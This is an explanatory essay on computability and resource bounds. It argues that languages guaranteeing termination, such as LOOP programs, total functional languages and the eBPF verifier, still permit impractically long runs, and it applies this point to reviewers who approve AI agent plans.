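# Why guaranteed termination does not bound running time or resource use

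## What does guaranteed termination promise, and what else does a reviewer need?

A total language is a programming language in which every program stops on every input. Most programming languages are not total, because programmers can write loops in them that never end. Designers of total languages leave out the constructs that make endless loops possible, so nobody has to study a program to learn whether it will finish.

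Guaranteed termination is appealing for AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. An agent plan is a program or script, written by or for an agent, that sets out which model and tool calls to make and in what order. A reviewer, who may be a person or another program, reads the plan and decides whether it may run. The harness is the software that runs an approved plan, makes the calls and enforces any limits. If the plan's author used a total language, the reviewer knows that the run will end, but not how long it will take or how much it will cost. A proof of termination does not necessarily put a useful limit on either.

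### The halting problem and how a language avoids it

The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. No procedure can do this correctly in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of the answer, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "loops forever". The procedure would be wrong about this program whichever answer it gave. Textbooks usually credit this result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Lucas (2021) recounts in *The origins of the halting problem* that the name and apparently the first statement come from a 1958 book by Martin Davis.

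The same argument rules out a general method for bounding running time. Suppose a method could take any program and return a number of steps within which the program must finish if it finishes at all. Anyone could then solve the halting problem by running the program for that many steps and checking whether it had stopped. Meyer and Ritchie concluded in *The complexity of loop programs* (1967) that one cannot, in general, bound a program's running time by looking at it.

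The result concerns a single procedure for all programs. For many individual programs, it is easy to tell whether they halt, and verification tools settle many harder cases. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tests whether language models can match such tools on C programs. A model that predicts a program will run forever must supply a witness as proof. In a total language the question does not arise, because the grammar excludes endless programs. There are two common ways to ensure this.

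One way to guarantee termination is to allow only counted loops. Meyer and Ritchie designed a language with five kinds of instruction: copy one register to another, add one to a register, set a register to zero, LOOP X, and END. The instructions between LOOP X and its matching END run as many times as the number X held when the loop began, even if X changes later. So a loop over X whose body adds one to X doubles X and then stops, instead of running forever. Every LOOP program halts because a program without loops takes one step per line, and a loop repeats a block that halts a fixed number of times. The same reasoning applies to loops nested to any depth.

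The functions that LOOP programs compute are exactly the primitive recursive functions. In the standard definition these start from a few trivial functions, such as adding one, and grow by two operations: substituting one function into another, and primitive recursion. Primitive recursion defines a function f from two functions g and h that are already available:

- f(x, 0) = g(x)
- f(x, y + 1) = h(x, y, f(x, y))

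Computing f(y + 1) requires f(y), then f(y − 1), and so on down to f(0), so the length of the countdown is known. Addition, multiplication, exponentiation and the function that gives the xth prime number are all primitive recursive.

The other way is to allow recursion, where a function calls itself, but only on shrinking data. In *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, Turner (1995) proposed that each recursive call must take as its argument a piece of the data that the function received, a rule that a compiler can check from the program text alone. A function that adds up the numbers in a tree may call itself on the left and right branches, and since every tree is finite, the calls run out. Turner later gave the approach its usual name in the title *Total Functional Programming*. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a related approach, in which an agent language attaches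 a number n to each agent call. Each call has a model write a program, which may itself contain agent calls, but only with numbers up to n − 1. This limits how deep sub-agents can nest, but does not by itself limit how many of them a program calls at each level.

Totality limits what a language can express, but less than one might expect. Turner (2006), in *Church's Thesis and Functional Programming*, notes that an always-terminating language must leave out some functions that do terminate, including its own interpreter. (If the language had one, it could express a program that takes a number n, runs the nth program on n, and adds one. That program would itself have some number k, so on input k it would have to return one more than it returns.) But if functions can take other functions as arguments, such a language can express every function of arithmetic that first-order number theory can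 prove total, which includes nearly anything a programmer would want. Because the language excludes so little, it also allows many programs that would run too long for any machine to finish.

The promise also depends on another of Turner's rules, that every built-in operation must return a result. Even 0/0 has a value, namely 0. The built-in operations of an agent plan include calls to models and to other companies' servers, which no language designer can force to return a result. Liu (2026) proves in *$\lambda_A$*, a formal language for composing agents, that an agent loop capped at n steps ends within n steps, assuming that each model call and each tool call ends. That assumption can fail. Shanghooshabad (2026) points out in *FAOPs*, a theory of agent workflows, that a service may never reply and a person may never answer. Such plans are guaranteed to terminate only if the harness gives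 up on an unanswered call after some fixed time.

### Costs, bounds and estimates

Meyer and Ritchie saw that a halting guarantee reveals little about running time. In any LOOP program, one can follow each instruction that changes a register with a line that adds one to a new counter. The result is still a LOOP program, so it halts, and the counter ends up holding the original program's running time. The running time of every LOOP program is therefore finite and computable. But they remarked that using this to predict how long a program runs amounts to saying that it "will run as long as it runs". Some LOOP programs a few lines long would outlast any computer. In *Bounded Loops*, a study of agent harnesses, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) make the same complaint on behalf of operators. Knowing that a procedure could settle whether a workflow halts does not reveal how much work comes first,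 and the operator needs "a number, in advance".

A number of what? Several resources are at stake, and they come apart.

Processor time is the time the machine spends executing the plan's own instructions. For an agent plan it is often trivial, because most of the run is spent waiting for replies. Elapsed time includes that waiting. A program can free and reuse memory, so the figure that matters is peak use. Tokens are the units of text by which providers meter and price language models, and money is the total charged for tokens, tools and machines. Under Shanghooshabad's rules for combining limits, a group of parallel steps takes as long as its slowest member but costs as much as all of them together.

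A reviewer also needs to count calls with outside effects, such as sending a message or writing to a database. A thousand unwanted emails might cost only a few cents, but stopping the program does not recall them.

A program's worst-case resource use is the most time or other resources that any run can consume, over every permitted input and, for an agent plan, every reply that a model or tool might give. A resource bound is a figure or formula that no run can exceed, whereas a run can exceed an estimate. The distinction is old in hard real-time engineering, where a controller must react before a deadline, but Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues complain in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem* (2008) that the literature keeps blurring it. Timing a program on many inputs and keeping the slowest result gives an estimate, which is generally too low because the worst input may not have been tried.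 They report that this was nonetheless the common method in most parts of industry. Real-time programmers already restrict themselves to programs that terminate, by forbidding or explicitly limiting recursion and setting a maximum count on every loop, but they still have to work out the timing afterwards.

A bound can be static or enforced at run time. A static bound is calculated from the program's text before the program runs, and it gives the reviewer a figure within which the plan will finish if it isn't interrupted. A run-time limit is a ceiling that the harness or machine enforces by stopping the program when it gets there. It works on any plan, including one nobody has read, but it may stop the plan with half the work done and most of the budget spent. Shanghooshabad acknowledges this and promises only that a run within the declared limits will finish or report failure. A static calculation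 can also use a run-time limit as an input, such as a cap that the harness enforces on the price of each call.

### Six tests of a usable cost bound

A bound can be true and still be no help to someone deciding whether a plan may run. A usable one passes six tests.

1. The reviewer knows it before the run. In the system of Bhardwaj and colleagues, the worst-case number of attempts follows from limits that the author writes down in one file, so an operator can work it out before authorising anything.

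2. It is a number in a unit the reviewer cares about. A count of attempts or loop iterations is a start, but it becomes a sum of money only with a ceiling on what one attempt may spend. A formula with unknown quantities in it needs values for them.

3. It is tight enough to inform a decision. Wilhelm and colleagues ask that a bound be safe, meaning never below the true figure, and also as close to it as possible. Meyer and Ritchie supply a neat failure. Their bound depends on a program's length and on how deeply its loops nest. A program that sets T to zero and then repeats a block T times finishes after one step, whatever the block contains, yet the bound grows with the block.

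4. It covers everything the plan calls. Shanghooshabad's version counts retries, cancellation and the reporting of failures as well as the main steps. Omissions are easy to make. From a cap of 20 steps and a price of $0.01 per model call, Liu derives a maximum of $0.20 per run, counting one call per step. But a step in Liu's own account makes a model call and then a tool call, so the $0.20 holds only if the tools are free.

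5. Something enforces it. When Bhardwaj and colleagues examined their own work they found, six times, a bound that they had declared in a readable place and enforced nowhere. Enforcement also has to reach the place where the cost arises. If a harness stops waiting for a remote job after 30 seconds and the job carries on, so may the charges.

6. It is cheap to check. The counter that Meyer and Ritchie add to a LOOP program gives an exact figure, but only after the program has done all its work. Finding a bound may be expensive, provided that the plan's author bears the expense and the reviewer can confirm the result quickly.

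The tests conflict. Wilhelm and colleagues describe how analysts make a static calculation feasible by discarding detail about the program and the machine, which raises the bound above the true worst case. A tighter bound usually requires more analysis, so the reviewer has more to trust.

### A plan that certainly stops

Consider an agent plan for checking the facts on some question. It makes one search, which returns up to d documents. It makes one model call per document to extract up to c claims. It then checks each claim in up to r attempts, each attempt being one search and one model call:

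```
documents = search(question)                 # at most d documents
for each document in documents:
    claims = model(extract, document)        # at most c claims
    for each claim in claims:
        repeat at most r times, until settled:
            evidence = search(claim)
            verdict  = model(check, claim, evidence)
```

If every call returns, even if only with an error after a timeout, and the harness cuts off any list longer than its cap, then the plan stops for any finite d, c and r. The proof works outward from the innermost step. Each attempt consists of two calls, so it ends. A claim gets at most r attempts, and fewer if it is settled early. A document yields at most c claims, and the list is complete before the plan checks the first one. The search yields at most d documents, also in a list that is complete before the plan starts on it. Each loop therefore repeats a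 step that ends, and the maximum number of repetitions is fixed before the loop begins. The same reasoning shows that every LOOP program halts.

The proof does not depend on how large d, c and r are, so it is the same for three documents as for three billion. It also does not depend on the length of a document, the choice of model or the price of a search, so a reviewer can accept the whole proof and still not know what the plan will cost.

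## How long can a program that is certain to stop keep running?

The fact-checking plan makes many calls only if its caps are large, but a short program can run for a very long time even if it contains only small numbers. At a billion steps a second, a twelve-line program in Meyer and Ritchie's LOOP language finishes in under a tenth of a millisecond on the input 4, but on the input 5 it takes a number of years that has 19,712 digits.

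### One, two and three nested loops

A LOOP program works on named registers, each holding a whole number of any size. Its running time is the number of times it copies a register, adds 1 to a register or sets a register to 0. Meyer and Ritchie leave the LOOP and END instructions out of the count for simplicity.

Written out, the loop that doubles a number is:

```
LOOP X
  X = X + 1
END
```

Its running time equals the input, so one loop of this kind is harmless.

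Put the doubling loop inside another loop and the program doubles repeatedly:

```
X = 0
X = X + 1
LOOP N
  LOOP X
    X = X + 1
  END
END
```

X starts at 1 and doubles N times, so it ends at 2^N. Going from 1 to 2 takes one step, from 2 to 4 takes two, from 4 to 8 takes four, and so on. Including the two opening lines, the program takes 2^N + 1 steps. For N = 10 that is 1,025 steps. For N = 64 it is about 1.8 × 10^19, which would take a machine executing a billion steps a second about 585 years.

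A third level of nesting repeats the whole of that calculation:

```
X = 0
X = X + 1
LOOP N
  Y = 0
  Y = Y + 1
  LOOP X
    LOOP Y
      Y = Y + 1
    END
  END
  X = Y
END
```

The lines between `Y = 0` and `X = Y` are the previous program with the variables renamed. They set Y to 2^X, and the program then copies Y into X. So each pass of the outer loop replaces X with 2^X, and X goes from 1 to 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and then 2^65536. After N passes, X is a tower of powers, 2^(2^(2^...)), with N twos in it. The run for N = 4 takes 65,568 steps. The run for N = 5 takes more than 2^65536 steps, a number with 19,729 digits.

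A running time this long doesn't require any input. Adding six lines at the top, one that sets N to zero and five that each add one to it, gives an eighteen-line program that reads nothing and would outlast the universe. A reviewer who scans the text for suspiciously large constants will find none, since the largest number written in it is 1. A memory limit would not help either, because the program's answer, 2^65536, fits in about eight kilobytes.

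### The Bounding Theorem

Meyer and Ritchie made the link between nesting and running time exact with a series of functions, one for each depth:

- f_0(x) = x + 1 if x is 0 or 1, and x + 2 if x is 2 or more
- f_{n+1}(x) = the result of starting from 1 and applying f_n to it x times

For x above zero, f_1(x) = 2x. Applying f_1 to 1 a total of x times gives f_2(x) = 2^x, and doing the same with f_2 gives f_3(x), a tower of x twos. The three programs above compute these functions.

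Their Bounding Theorem covers every LOOP program. If a program has k instructions and its loops nest to depth n, its running time is at most the result of applying f_n k times to the largest input. Both k and n are visible in the program's text, so finding this static bound takes no ingenuity.

The bound is also very loose. The program for 2^N has seven instructions and depth two, so the bound is a tower of seven twos with N on top. At N = 1 the program takes three steps, while the bound is far beyond 2^65536. Meyer and Ritchie say that their bounds cannot be of practical value. They wanted the functions for sorting programs into classes, and the theorem works well for that. Each extra level of nesting lets programs compute functions that no program within the previous level's bounds can compute. From depth two upwards, the converse also holds. If a LOOP program computes a function in a running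 time no greater than f_n applied a fixed number of times, then a program with loops nested at most n deep can compute it.

They prove this converse by rewriting the program. Each instruction gets a flag and runs only when its flag is on. When it runs, it also turns on the flag of the instruction that should come next. A single loop then goes through all the instructions, making at least as many passes as the original program took steps.

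The same trick works on programs from outside the LOOP language. *Primitive Recursive Functions For A Working Programmer* (matklad, 2024) uses it to argue that total languages restrict practically nothing. If a program in an ordinary language finishes within 2^(2^N) steps on an input of size N, a counted loop can do the same job by making 2^(2^N) passes and simulating one step in each, and it is certain to stop. Nearly every algorithm in practical use is faster than that, so nearly every algorithm has a version in a language of counted loops.

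### Nesting can overstate the cost, and no procedure always detects it

Some programs contain deeply nested loops but hardly run them, like the earlier program that repeats a block zero times. A natural response is to write a better analyser that detects when a deeply nested program is fast.

Meyer and Ritchie proved that such an analyser can never be complete. For any n of three or more, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program of depth n, whether f_{n−1} applied some fixed number of times bounds the program's running time.

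To see why, suppose someone wants to know whether an ordinary program M, which may contain endless loops, ever stops. They write a LOOP program with one input, X. It first simulates M for X steps, and two levels of nesting are enough for this. It sets a register H to 1 if M has stopped by then and to 0 otherwise. Next it sets N to 0 and uses a loop over H to copy X into N if H is 1. Finally, it runs the tower program on N.

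If M never stops, N is always zero, and the program takes little longer than the simulation. If M does stop, then for every large enough X the program builds a tower of X twos. A method that could tell the fast case from the slow one for any M would solve the halting problem, because it would determine whether M stops.

So even when a language guarantees that every program stops, no method can determine for every program whether it is fast. An analyser can still handle many programs well, and the result does not apply to some weaker loop languages. But however many special cases analysts add, there will always be infinitely many programs for which they can do essentially no better than the Bounding Theorem.

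Meyer and Ritchie wrote that if no function smaller than f_7 bounds a program's running time, the program "might just as well contain an infinite loop". Either way, the computation would not end within the lifetime of the galaxy on any input larger than two.

Because of the exception for inputs up to two, someone who tested such programs only on the inputs 1 and 2 would see no difference between them. At every level, f_n(1) is 2 and f_n(2) is 4. The levels differ widely at an input of 3, where f_3(3) is 16, f_4(3) is 65,536, and f_5(3) is a tower of 65,536 twos.

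They added that similar objections apply to a bound of x^7, so a polynomial bound can be useless too. For an input of 1,000, x^7 allows 10^21 steps.

### The Ackermann function

Every LOOP program has some fixed depth, so a program with one more loop can always outgrow it. A function whose level rises along with its input outgrows all of them. Wilhelm Ackermann published the best-known example in 1928, and most authors now use a simpler version by Rózsa Péter and Raphael Robinson, which Matos (2016), in *Total recursive functions that are not primitive recursive*, sets out as follows:

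- A(0, n) = n + 1
- A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1), if m is above zero
- A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1)), if both are above zero

As m increases, the function goes through the same stages of growth as the nested loops. A(1, n) is n + 2, A(2, n) is 2n + 3, and A(3, n) is 2^(n+3) − 3. A(4, n) is a tower of n + 3 twos, minus 3, so A(4, 0) is 13, A(4, 1) is 65,533, and A(4, 2) is 2^65536 − 3. The three-line definition changes numbers only by adding or subtracting one, so its running time is at least proportional to the result, and nobody will ever finish computing A(4, 2) with it.

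The proof that no LOOP program computes the function relies on one lemma. nLab's *partial recursive function* gives the proof for a close variant, writing A_n for the function at level n and A(x) for A_x(x). By the lemma, every primitive recursive function has some A_n that is at least as large on all inputs from 3 upwards. If A were primitive recursive, A(x) + 1 would be too, so some A_n would match or exceed it. At the input n this gives A(n) + 1 ≤ A_n(n) = A(n), which is impossible.

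Yet the Ackermann function always stops. Each recursive call either decreases m, or keeps m the same and decreases n. When n reaches 0, the next call must decrease m, so m eventually reaches 0 and the recursion ends.

One might expect a total language to exclude it, as the LOOP language does. Many don't. Turner points out that the Ackermann function lies beyond primitive recursion only when functions must take numbers as arguments. If they can take other functions, four equations are enough:

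- Ack(0) = the function that adds one
- Ack(m + 1) = Iter(Ack(m))
- Iter(f)(0) = f(1)
- Iter(f)(n + 1) = f(Iter(f)(n))

Every recursion here counts down by one, so a compiler that checks for shrinking arguments accepts the function. It can also be written in Dhall, a total language for configuration files. *Why Dhall advertises the absence of Turing-completeness* (2020), a post by Dhall's designer on the blog Haskell for all, includes an implementation. Total languages that are pleasant to program in therefore allow even longer runs than nested loops do.

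### What a termination proof reveals about running time

Many termination proofs use a ranking function, a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. The simplest kind is a single whole number. If it starts at n and falls by at least one at each step, the program takes at most n steps, so in this case the termination proof also bounds the running time.

In principle, every deterministic program that stops has a ranking function of this kind: the number of steps it has left. But Schmitz (2014) observes in *Complexity Bounds for Ordinal-Based Termination* that no procedure can compute that number in general, and that even where a single-number ranking exists, it is often too hard to find or check. People proving termination therefore prefer simpler rankings with several parts.

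A common choice is a pair of numbers in lexicographic order, the order of words in a dictionary. The pair falls if the left number falls, whatever happens to the right one, or if the left number stays put and the right one falls. This is the argument just given for the Ackermann function. Such a pair cannot fall forever, but it can fall for as long as one likes:

(1, 0), (0, n), (0, n − 1), ..., (0, 1), (0, 0)

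The sequence always starts from (1, 0) and has n + 2 pairs, where n can be arbitrarily large, so the starting pair does not limit the length. The length depends on how much the right number can increase when the left one decreases.

Schmitz remarks that a deterministic program cannot jump to an arbitrary value once the user has provided the inputs. Such a jump can happen when the value comes from outside during the run, as it does whenever an agent plan loops over a list that a model returns. If the harness cuts every such list to B items and the left number starts at A, the run can pass through at most (A + 1)(B + 1) pairs. The caps in the fact-checking plan limit the run in this way.

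A fixed cap on the resets gives a bound that is a product. If the cap can grow during the run, even slowly, the bound grows quickly. *Ackermannian and Primitive-Recursive Bounds with Dickson's Lemma* (Figueira, Figueira and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which neither number may exceed three plus the number of steps taken so far. The first stretch runs from (3, 3) to (3, 0) and contains four pairs. The right number may then restart at 7, so the next stretch contains eight pairs, and the following two contain 16 and 32, for a total of 60. Starting from (63, 63) under the corresponding rule, the descent could pass through about 10^21 pairs.

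If each step can double a number, the descent becomes as long as anything the three nested loops produce. Schmitz's example is a small loop with three variables, in which the program may take either branch each time:

```
while x >= 0 and y >= 0:
    either:  x = x - 1;  n = 2n
    or:      y = y - 1;  x = n;  n = 2n
```

The pair (y, x) falls on every pass, so the loop stops, and a termination prover can find this argument automatically. If the loop starts with x = 1, y = 4 and n = 1, and takes the upper branch until x is zero before each use of the lower one, the successive resets set x to 2, 16, 2,097,152, and then a number with more than 600,000 digits. In general, the number of passes in such a run exceeds a tower of powers of height y.

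Schmitz gives an exact formula for the longest possible descent, given a limit on how fast the numbers can grow in a single step. If the ranking is a pair of numbers that grow at most linearly per step, the bound is on the order of a tower of powers, and each further number in the ranking raises it by another level. He concedes that practitioners mostly want polynomial bounds and that his are far larger, but no better general bound is possible, because some programs with such proofs do run that long. Other programs with the same kind of proof may finish quickly, and the proof alone doesn't show which ones will.

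Figueira and colleagues reach similar conclusions about another widely used tool, Dickson's lemma. By this lemma, any infinite sequence of lists of k whole numbers contains a list that is followed later by one at least as large in every position. If a program's successive states never contain such a pair, the sequence must be finite and the program stops. A proof by this lemma gives some information about running time, although according to the paper many people in the field felt that it gives none that is useful. If the numbers grow at most linearly, the length of the run is a primitive recursive function for each fixed k, but when k is itself part of the input, the length grows like the Ackermann function.

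They also show that some programs can run this long. In one example, each pass of a loop picks one of k counters, lowers it by one, and resets all the counters to its right to a number that doubles every time. With two counters that start at m or above, the loop can run more times than an exponential tower of m twos. With three, the number of passes can exceed a function one level higher still.

Older results come from term rewriting, a model of computation in which a program is a set of rules for replacing one expression with another. *Termination proofs and the length of derivations* (Hofbauer and Lautemann, 1989) examines what various proof methods imply about the longest chain of replacements. One method, polynomial interpretation, uses polynomials to assign every expression a whole number that each replacement lowers. The starting number therefore bounds the length of the chain, but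 this bound is doubly exponential, of the order of 2^(2^n) for an expression of size n. Even a modest expression can receive an enormous number, because polynomials allow repeated squaring, and starting from 2 and squaring n times gives 2^(2^n). Another method, the Knuth–Bendix ordering, can prove termination for systems whose chain lengths are not bounded by any primitive recursive function. Both findings are tight, meaning that some systems do have chains this long.

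Later methods prove termination for more systems and allow longer runs. Schmitz lists a 1995 result by Weiermann that one popular method implies only a multiply recursive bound, and the multiply recursive functions include the Ackermann function. Moser and Schnabl (2011) found the same bound for a version of the dependency pair framework, again with examples that reach it. A reviewer told only that a program terminates should therefore ask which argument the prover used and what limits the growth of the numbers in that argument, because without both answers almost any running time remains possible.

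### Backtracking in regular expressions

Some regular expressions, the patterns programmers write to find text, take exponential time. Programmers can write one of these by accident, unlike a program whose running time is a tower of powers.

Many regular-expression engines work by backtracking. They try one way of fitting the pattern to the text and, if that fails, return to the last choice and try the next option. A finite text offers finitely many choices, so for ordinary patterns the search always stops.

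The pattern `(a+)+$` matches one or more groups, each made of one or more letters a, followed by the end of the text. On the text aaab, the engine first takes all three letters as one group, finds b where the text should end, and backs up. It then tries the groupings (aa)(a), (aa), (a)(aa), (a)(a)(a), (a)(a) and (a). All seven attempts fail. For n letters a followed by b, there are 2^n − 1 such attempts, counting only those that begin at the first letter. Thirty letters require about a billion attempts. With 64 letters, an engine with no safeguards that makes a billion attempts a second would need 585 years, the same as the two nested loops.

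Cloudflare, a company whose servers stand between websites and their visitors, had a worldwide failure of this kind. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) is the company's own account. At 13:42 UTC an engineer released a firewall rule meant to detect an attack on web pages, and it reached every machine in seconds. The rule contained a regular expression that backtracked heavily, which drove the processors that handle web traffic to nearly 100% use across the network. Visitors got error pages, and at one point a colleague told Graham-Cumming that 80% of the traffic had gone. The team switched the firewall off worldwide at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal by 14:09, 27 minutes after the release.

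The rule was running in a trial mode in which it could not block anyone. It still had to run.

The critical part of the pattern amounts to `.*.*=.*`, meaning anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything. Matching it against `x=x` takes 23 steps. With two x's after the equals sign it takes 33, with three 45, and with twenty 555. These figures fit the formula n² + 7n + 15, where n is the number of x's after the sign. This growth is quadratic, far slower than for `(a+)+$`, but it still reaches 100 million steps for a text of 10,000 characters. Texts that don't match take more steps, such as 4,067 for twenty x's with no equals sign. A program with a polynomial running time can therefore do serious damage if it runs on every request that a large network handles.

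Ordinary review did not catch the problem. A colleague had approved the change, and the tests passed because they checked which requests the rule blocked and did not look for excessive processor use. The logs showed that the tests took no longer than before. Some weeks earlier, engineers had mistakenly removed a safeguard against runaway expressions while trying to reduce the firewall's processor use.

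Ken Thompson had described a better method, which avoids backtracking, in 1968. The engine tracks every position in the pattern that it could have reached, and moves all of them forward together as it reads each character. It reads each character only once, and the number of positions depends only on the pattern, so for a given pattern the time is at most proportional to the length of the text. Engines of this type lack a few features, such as patterns that refer back to text matched earlier, but a reviewer who knows the pattern and the maximum length of the text has a usable bound on the work.

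Cloudflare decided to switch to one of two engines with such guarantees, re2 or Rust's. It also restored the safeguard on processor use and inspected all 3,868 of its managed firewall rules by hand. matklad thinks only two approaches to guaranteeing execution time work. One is to make processing directly and obviously proportional to input size, and the other is to count down at every step and stop at zero. The engine switch corresponds closely to the first approach, and the restored safeguard to the second.

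### What termination is still good for

matklad's verdict on total languages is harsh. In practice a program that never stops is no different from one that stops after a billion years, so anyone who needs protection from the former also needs protection from the latter, and a total language offers only half of that. A contributor to the forum thread *Config languages (and Dhall)* makes the same complaint about Dhall and adds that banning recursion really limits what one can write.

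Haskell for all, the blog of Dhall's designer, concedes that totality alone does not give a language many safety guarantees, and that short Dhall functions can run for longer than the age of the universe. The post still defends advertising totality, because a language that achieves it must have got several other things right and because the label appeals to Dhall's intended users. matklad partly agrees, describing "non-Turing-complete" as a rallying cry for properties that are harder to name. For example, a configuration language should give the same result on every machine and have no access to files or secrets. A designer can provide these properties without totality, and a reviewer should check for them separately.

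Dhall's release announcement, Haskell for all (2016), explains that every Dhall expression reduces to a standard form in a finite number of steps. A reader of a tangled configuration file can therefore evaluate it and read the plain result. This is useful for the short files that people actually write, even though a file could in theory take impractically long to evaluate.

Turner argued for total languages because he wanted programs to obey ordinary mathematics, not for the sake of speed. In most languages a programmer cannot assume that e − e = 0, because e might be a calculation that never finishes. Proof by induction needs extra precautions for the same reason. A total language removes both problems. The order of evaluation also no longer affects the result, so a compiler can choose the most efficient order or run parts in parallel. The language is simpler too, because it needs only one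 version of the operation "and". Designers of ordinary languages must choose between four, depending on what should happen when one side never returns a value.

He also thought programmers would lose little by following his rules. He estimated that about 80% of the algorithms people ordinarily write already fit them, and that many others need only some rearrangement. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, breaks the rules, but a version that first builds a tree follows them and makes exactly the same comparisons. He left open whether every useful algorithm has an equally fast version that fits the rules.

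Some programs, such as operating systems, are supposed to run indefinitely. To allow for these, Turner introduced a separate type for endless streams, which he called codata, with rules that guarantee each next item arrives after finitely many steps. An agent that answers requests day and night could be such a program. The guarantee would then apply to each reply, while total resource use would grow for as long as requests kept coming.

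Another argument for totality is that it helps automatic tools. An abstract at the programming conference SPLASH (2020) argues that Turing-completeness limits what such tools can do for programmers, and cites Rice's theorem, by which no procedure can decide any non-trivial question about the behaviour of arbitrary programs. The argument has some force for questions about results, since reasoning about them is simpler when every expression has a value. It is much weaker for questions about running time or resource use. The LOOP language is about as restricted as a general-purpose language can be, yet Meyer and Ritchie showed that no tool can reliably tell its fast programs from its slow ones.

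A reviewer who mainly wants a limit on running time can get termination as a by-product. As matklad points out, an implementation of any language can count steps and stop with an error after a billion, so that every program in that language terminates. The step counter cannot provide Turner's guarantee that the program returns a value, because a run that hits the limit returns only an error.

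## What do instruction limits bound?

Programmers use the name "instruction limit" for three different limits. A length limit caps the number of instructions in a program's text. An examination limit caps the number of instructions that a checker will work through before it gives up and rejects the program. An execution limit, such as a counter that stops a program after a billion steps, caps the number of instructions that the machine carries out during a run. Loops can make these numbers very different. A ten-instruction program with a loop may execute ten billion instructions, and a checker may examine anywhere from ten to ten billion before accepting the program, depending on how it treats loops.

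The best-documented case is eBPF, a system for running small programs inside the Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware. It has a length limit and an examination limit but no general execution limit. Administrators use eBPF to filter network traffic, measure performance and detect attacks. Each program attaches to an event, such as the arrival of a packet, and runs whenever the event occurs. A slow program would delay the kernel, so a verifier checks every program when a user loads it and rejects any that it cannot show to be safe. Much like the reviewer of an agent plan, the verifier decides from a program's text whether it may run.

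### How the verifier walks a program

*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) describes the check. The verifier first maps which instructions can follow which, and rejects programs with unreachable instructions or obvious endless loops. It then executes the program symbolically, tracking the range of values each register could hold instead of one particular value. At a conditional jump, it tries to work out which branch the program will take. If both are possible, it copies its current state, follows one branch, and puts the other on a list for later. It continues until every path has reached an exit.

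Twenty independent if-statements in a row produce 2^20 paths, about a million, although any single run follows one of them and might finish in sixty instructions. The verifier avoids most of the repetition by state pruning. It saves its state at certain points in the program, and if another path later reaches the same point in an equivalent state, the verifier skips the rest of that path. States can be equivalent even if they differ in variables that the program will not use again.

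The verifier shows that a program terminates by following every path to its end within a fixed amount of work, without looking for a ranking function. It rejects any program for which it cannot do this, whether the program runs forever or is just too large to check within that limit.

That fixed amount of work is the examination limit. According to Cilium's *Did you know?* (2021), a note from a networking project built on eBPF, the original length limit was 4,096 instructions and the original examination limit was 32,768. Kernel developers raised the examination limit four times, reaching one million in Linux 5.2. In that release they also dropped the length limit for users with administrative rights over eBPF. Other users still face the limit of 4,096. For users with those rights, length matters only because the verifier has to examine each instruction at least once, so a program of a million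 instructions could load only if it had no branches.

For some years these limits did restrict running time. Corbet (2018) reported in *Bounded loops in BPF programs* that the verifier still rejected any program containing a loop. Programmers who needed repetition had the compiler copy out the loop's body as many times as necessary. A program that only moves forward executes each instruction at most once, so a program limited to 4,096 instructions could execute no more than that number.

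Linux 5.3 introduced bounded loops, which the verifier walks one pass at a time. A run could then execute more instructions than the program contains, but still no more than the verifier examined, because every run follows a path through the examined steps and takes each step at most once. Pruning doesn't change this, provided that the verifier prunes a path only when it matches a state from which the verifier has already followed every path to an exit. A run could therefore execute at most a million of the program's own instructions, which takes about a millisecond at one nanosecond each.

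Programmers found the limit on examined instructions tight. In an example from eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF*, the verifier examines a few thousand instructions for a loop of up to 100 passes with 20 instructions and a few branches in its body. A loop over every byte of a network packet usually exceeds the limit. The packet's length is a 16-bit number, so the verifier has to allow for 65,535 passes, or 1.3 million instructions if the body has 20. The documentation suggests scanning only the first 100 bytes.

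In their conference talk *When BPF programs need to die*, Sahu and Williams state that a verified program always ends in an insignificant time, a conclusion that such limits seem to support. On the next slide, they put asterisks around "insignificant".

### How short programs came to run long

Developers added bpf_loop in Linux 5.17 to get around the examination limit. It is a helper function, meaning ordinary kernel code that eBPF programs can call and the verifier does not check. A program passes bpf_loop a number and one of its own functions, and bpf_loop calls the function that many times.

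The verifier normally simulates the function only until another pass would reveal nothing new about the program's state, which often happens almost immediately. If every pass reveals something new, the verifier simulates the passes up to their maximum number, as a test by Zingerman (2023) confirms. It can rely on the loop to end because the helper counts the passes.

According to the test results in the commit by Starovoitov, one of eBPF's maintainers, replacing an ordinary loop with bpf_loop cut both verification time and the number of instructions checked by about 99%. This reduced only the work of checking the program, since the machine still has to run every iteration of the loop.

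The helper accepted at most 2^23 passes, or 8,388,608, when it was introduced. eBPF Docs' *Helper function bpf_loop* gives the same cap today, and a larger number produces an error. But the function that bpf_loop repeats may itself call bpf_loop, and then the caps multiply:

| Nested loops | Passes of the innermost loop | Time at one nanosecond a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^23, about 8.4 million | 8.4 milliseconds |
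| 2 | 2^46, about 7.0 × 10^13 | 19.5 hours |
| 3 | 2^69, about 5.9 × 10^20 | 18,700 years |

Time grows more slowly here than in Meyer and Ritchie's LOOP language, where one loop can increase the number of times the next one runs. Here each level multiplies the time by at most a fixed number, though by the third level the slower growth makes little practical difference.

A nanosecond is realistic for a pass that does nothing. *Timed may_goto* (Dwivedi, 2025) measured between 0.36 and 1.19 nanoseconds per empty pass for related kinds of loop on an Intel server. Passes that do useful work take longer. Sahu and Williams show a program that prints "Hello World" on every pass of a 100,000-pass loop, nested inside a 1,000-pass loop. It runs for about two minutes, or 1.2 microseconds per line. At that rate, two nested loops, each at the full cap, would take 2.7 years.

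Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) tested this on a running kernel in *Kernel extension verification is untenable*. The verifier accepted their program, which used nested calls to bpf_loop to read and write random entries in a table. They could set the running time by changing the loop counts, and let the program run for 800 seconds. They calculated that more nesting, combined with tail calls, which pass execution from one eBPF program to another, could make a program run for millions of years.

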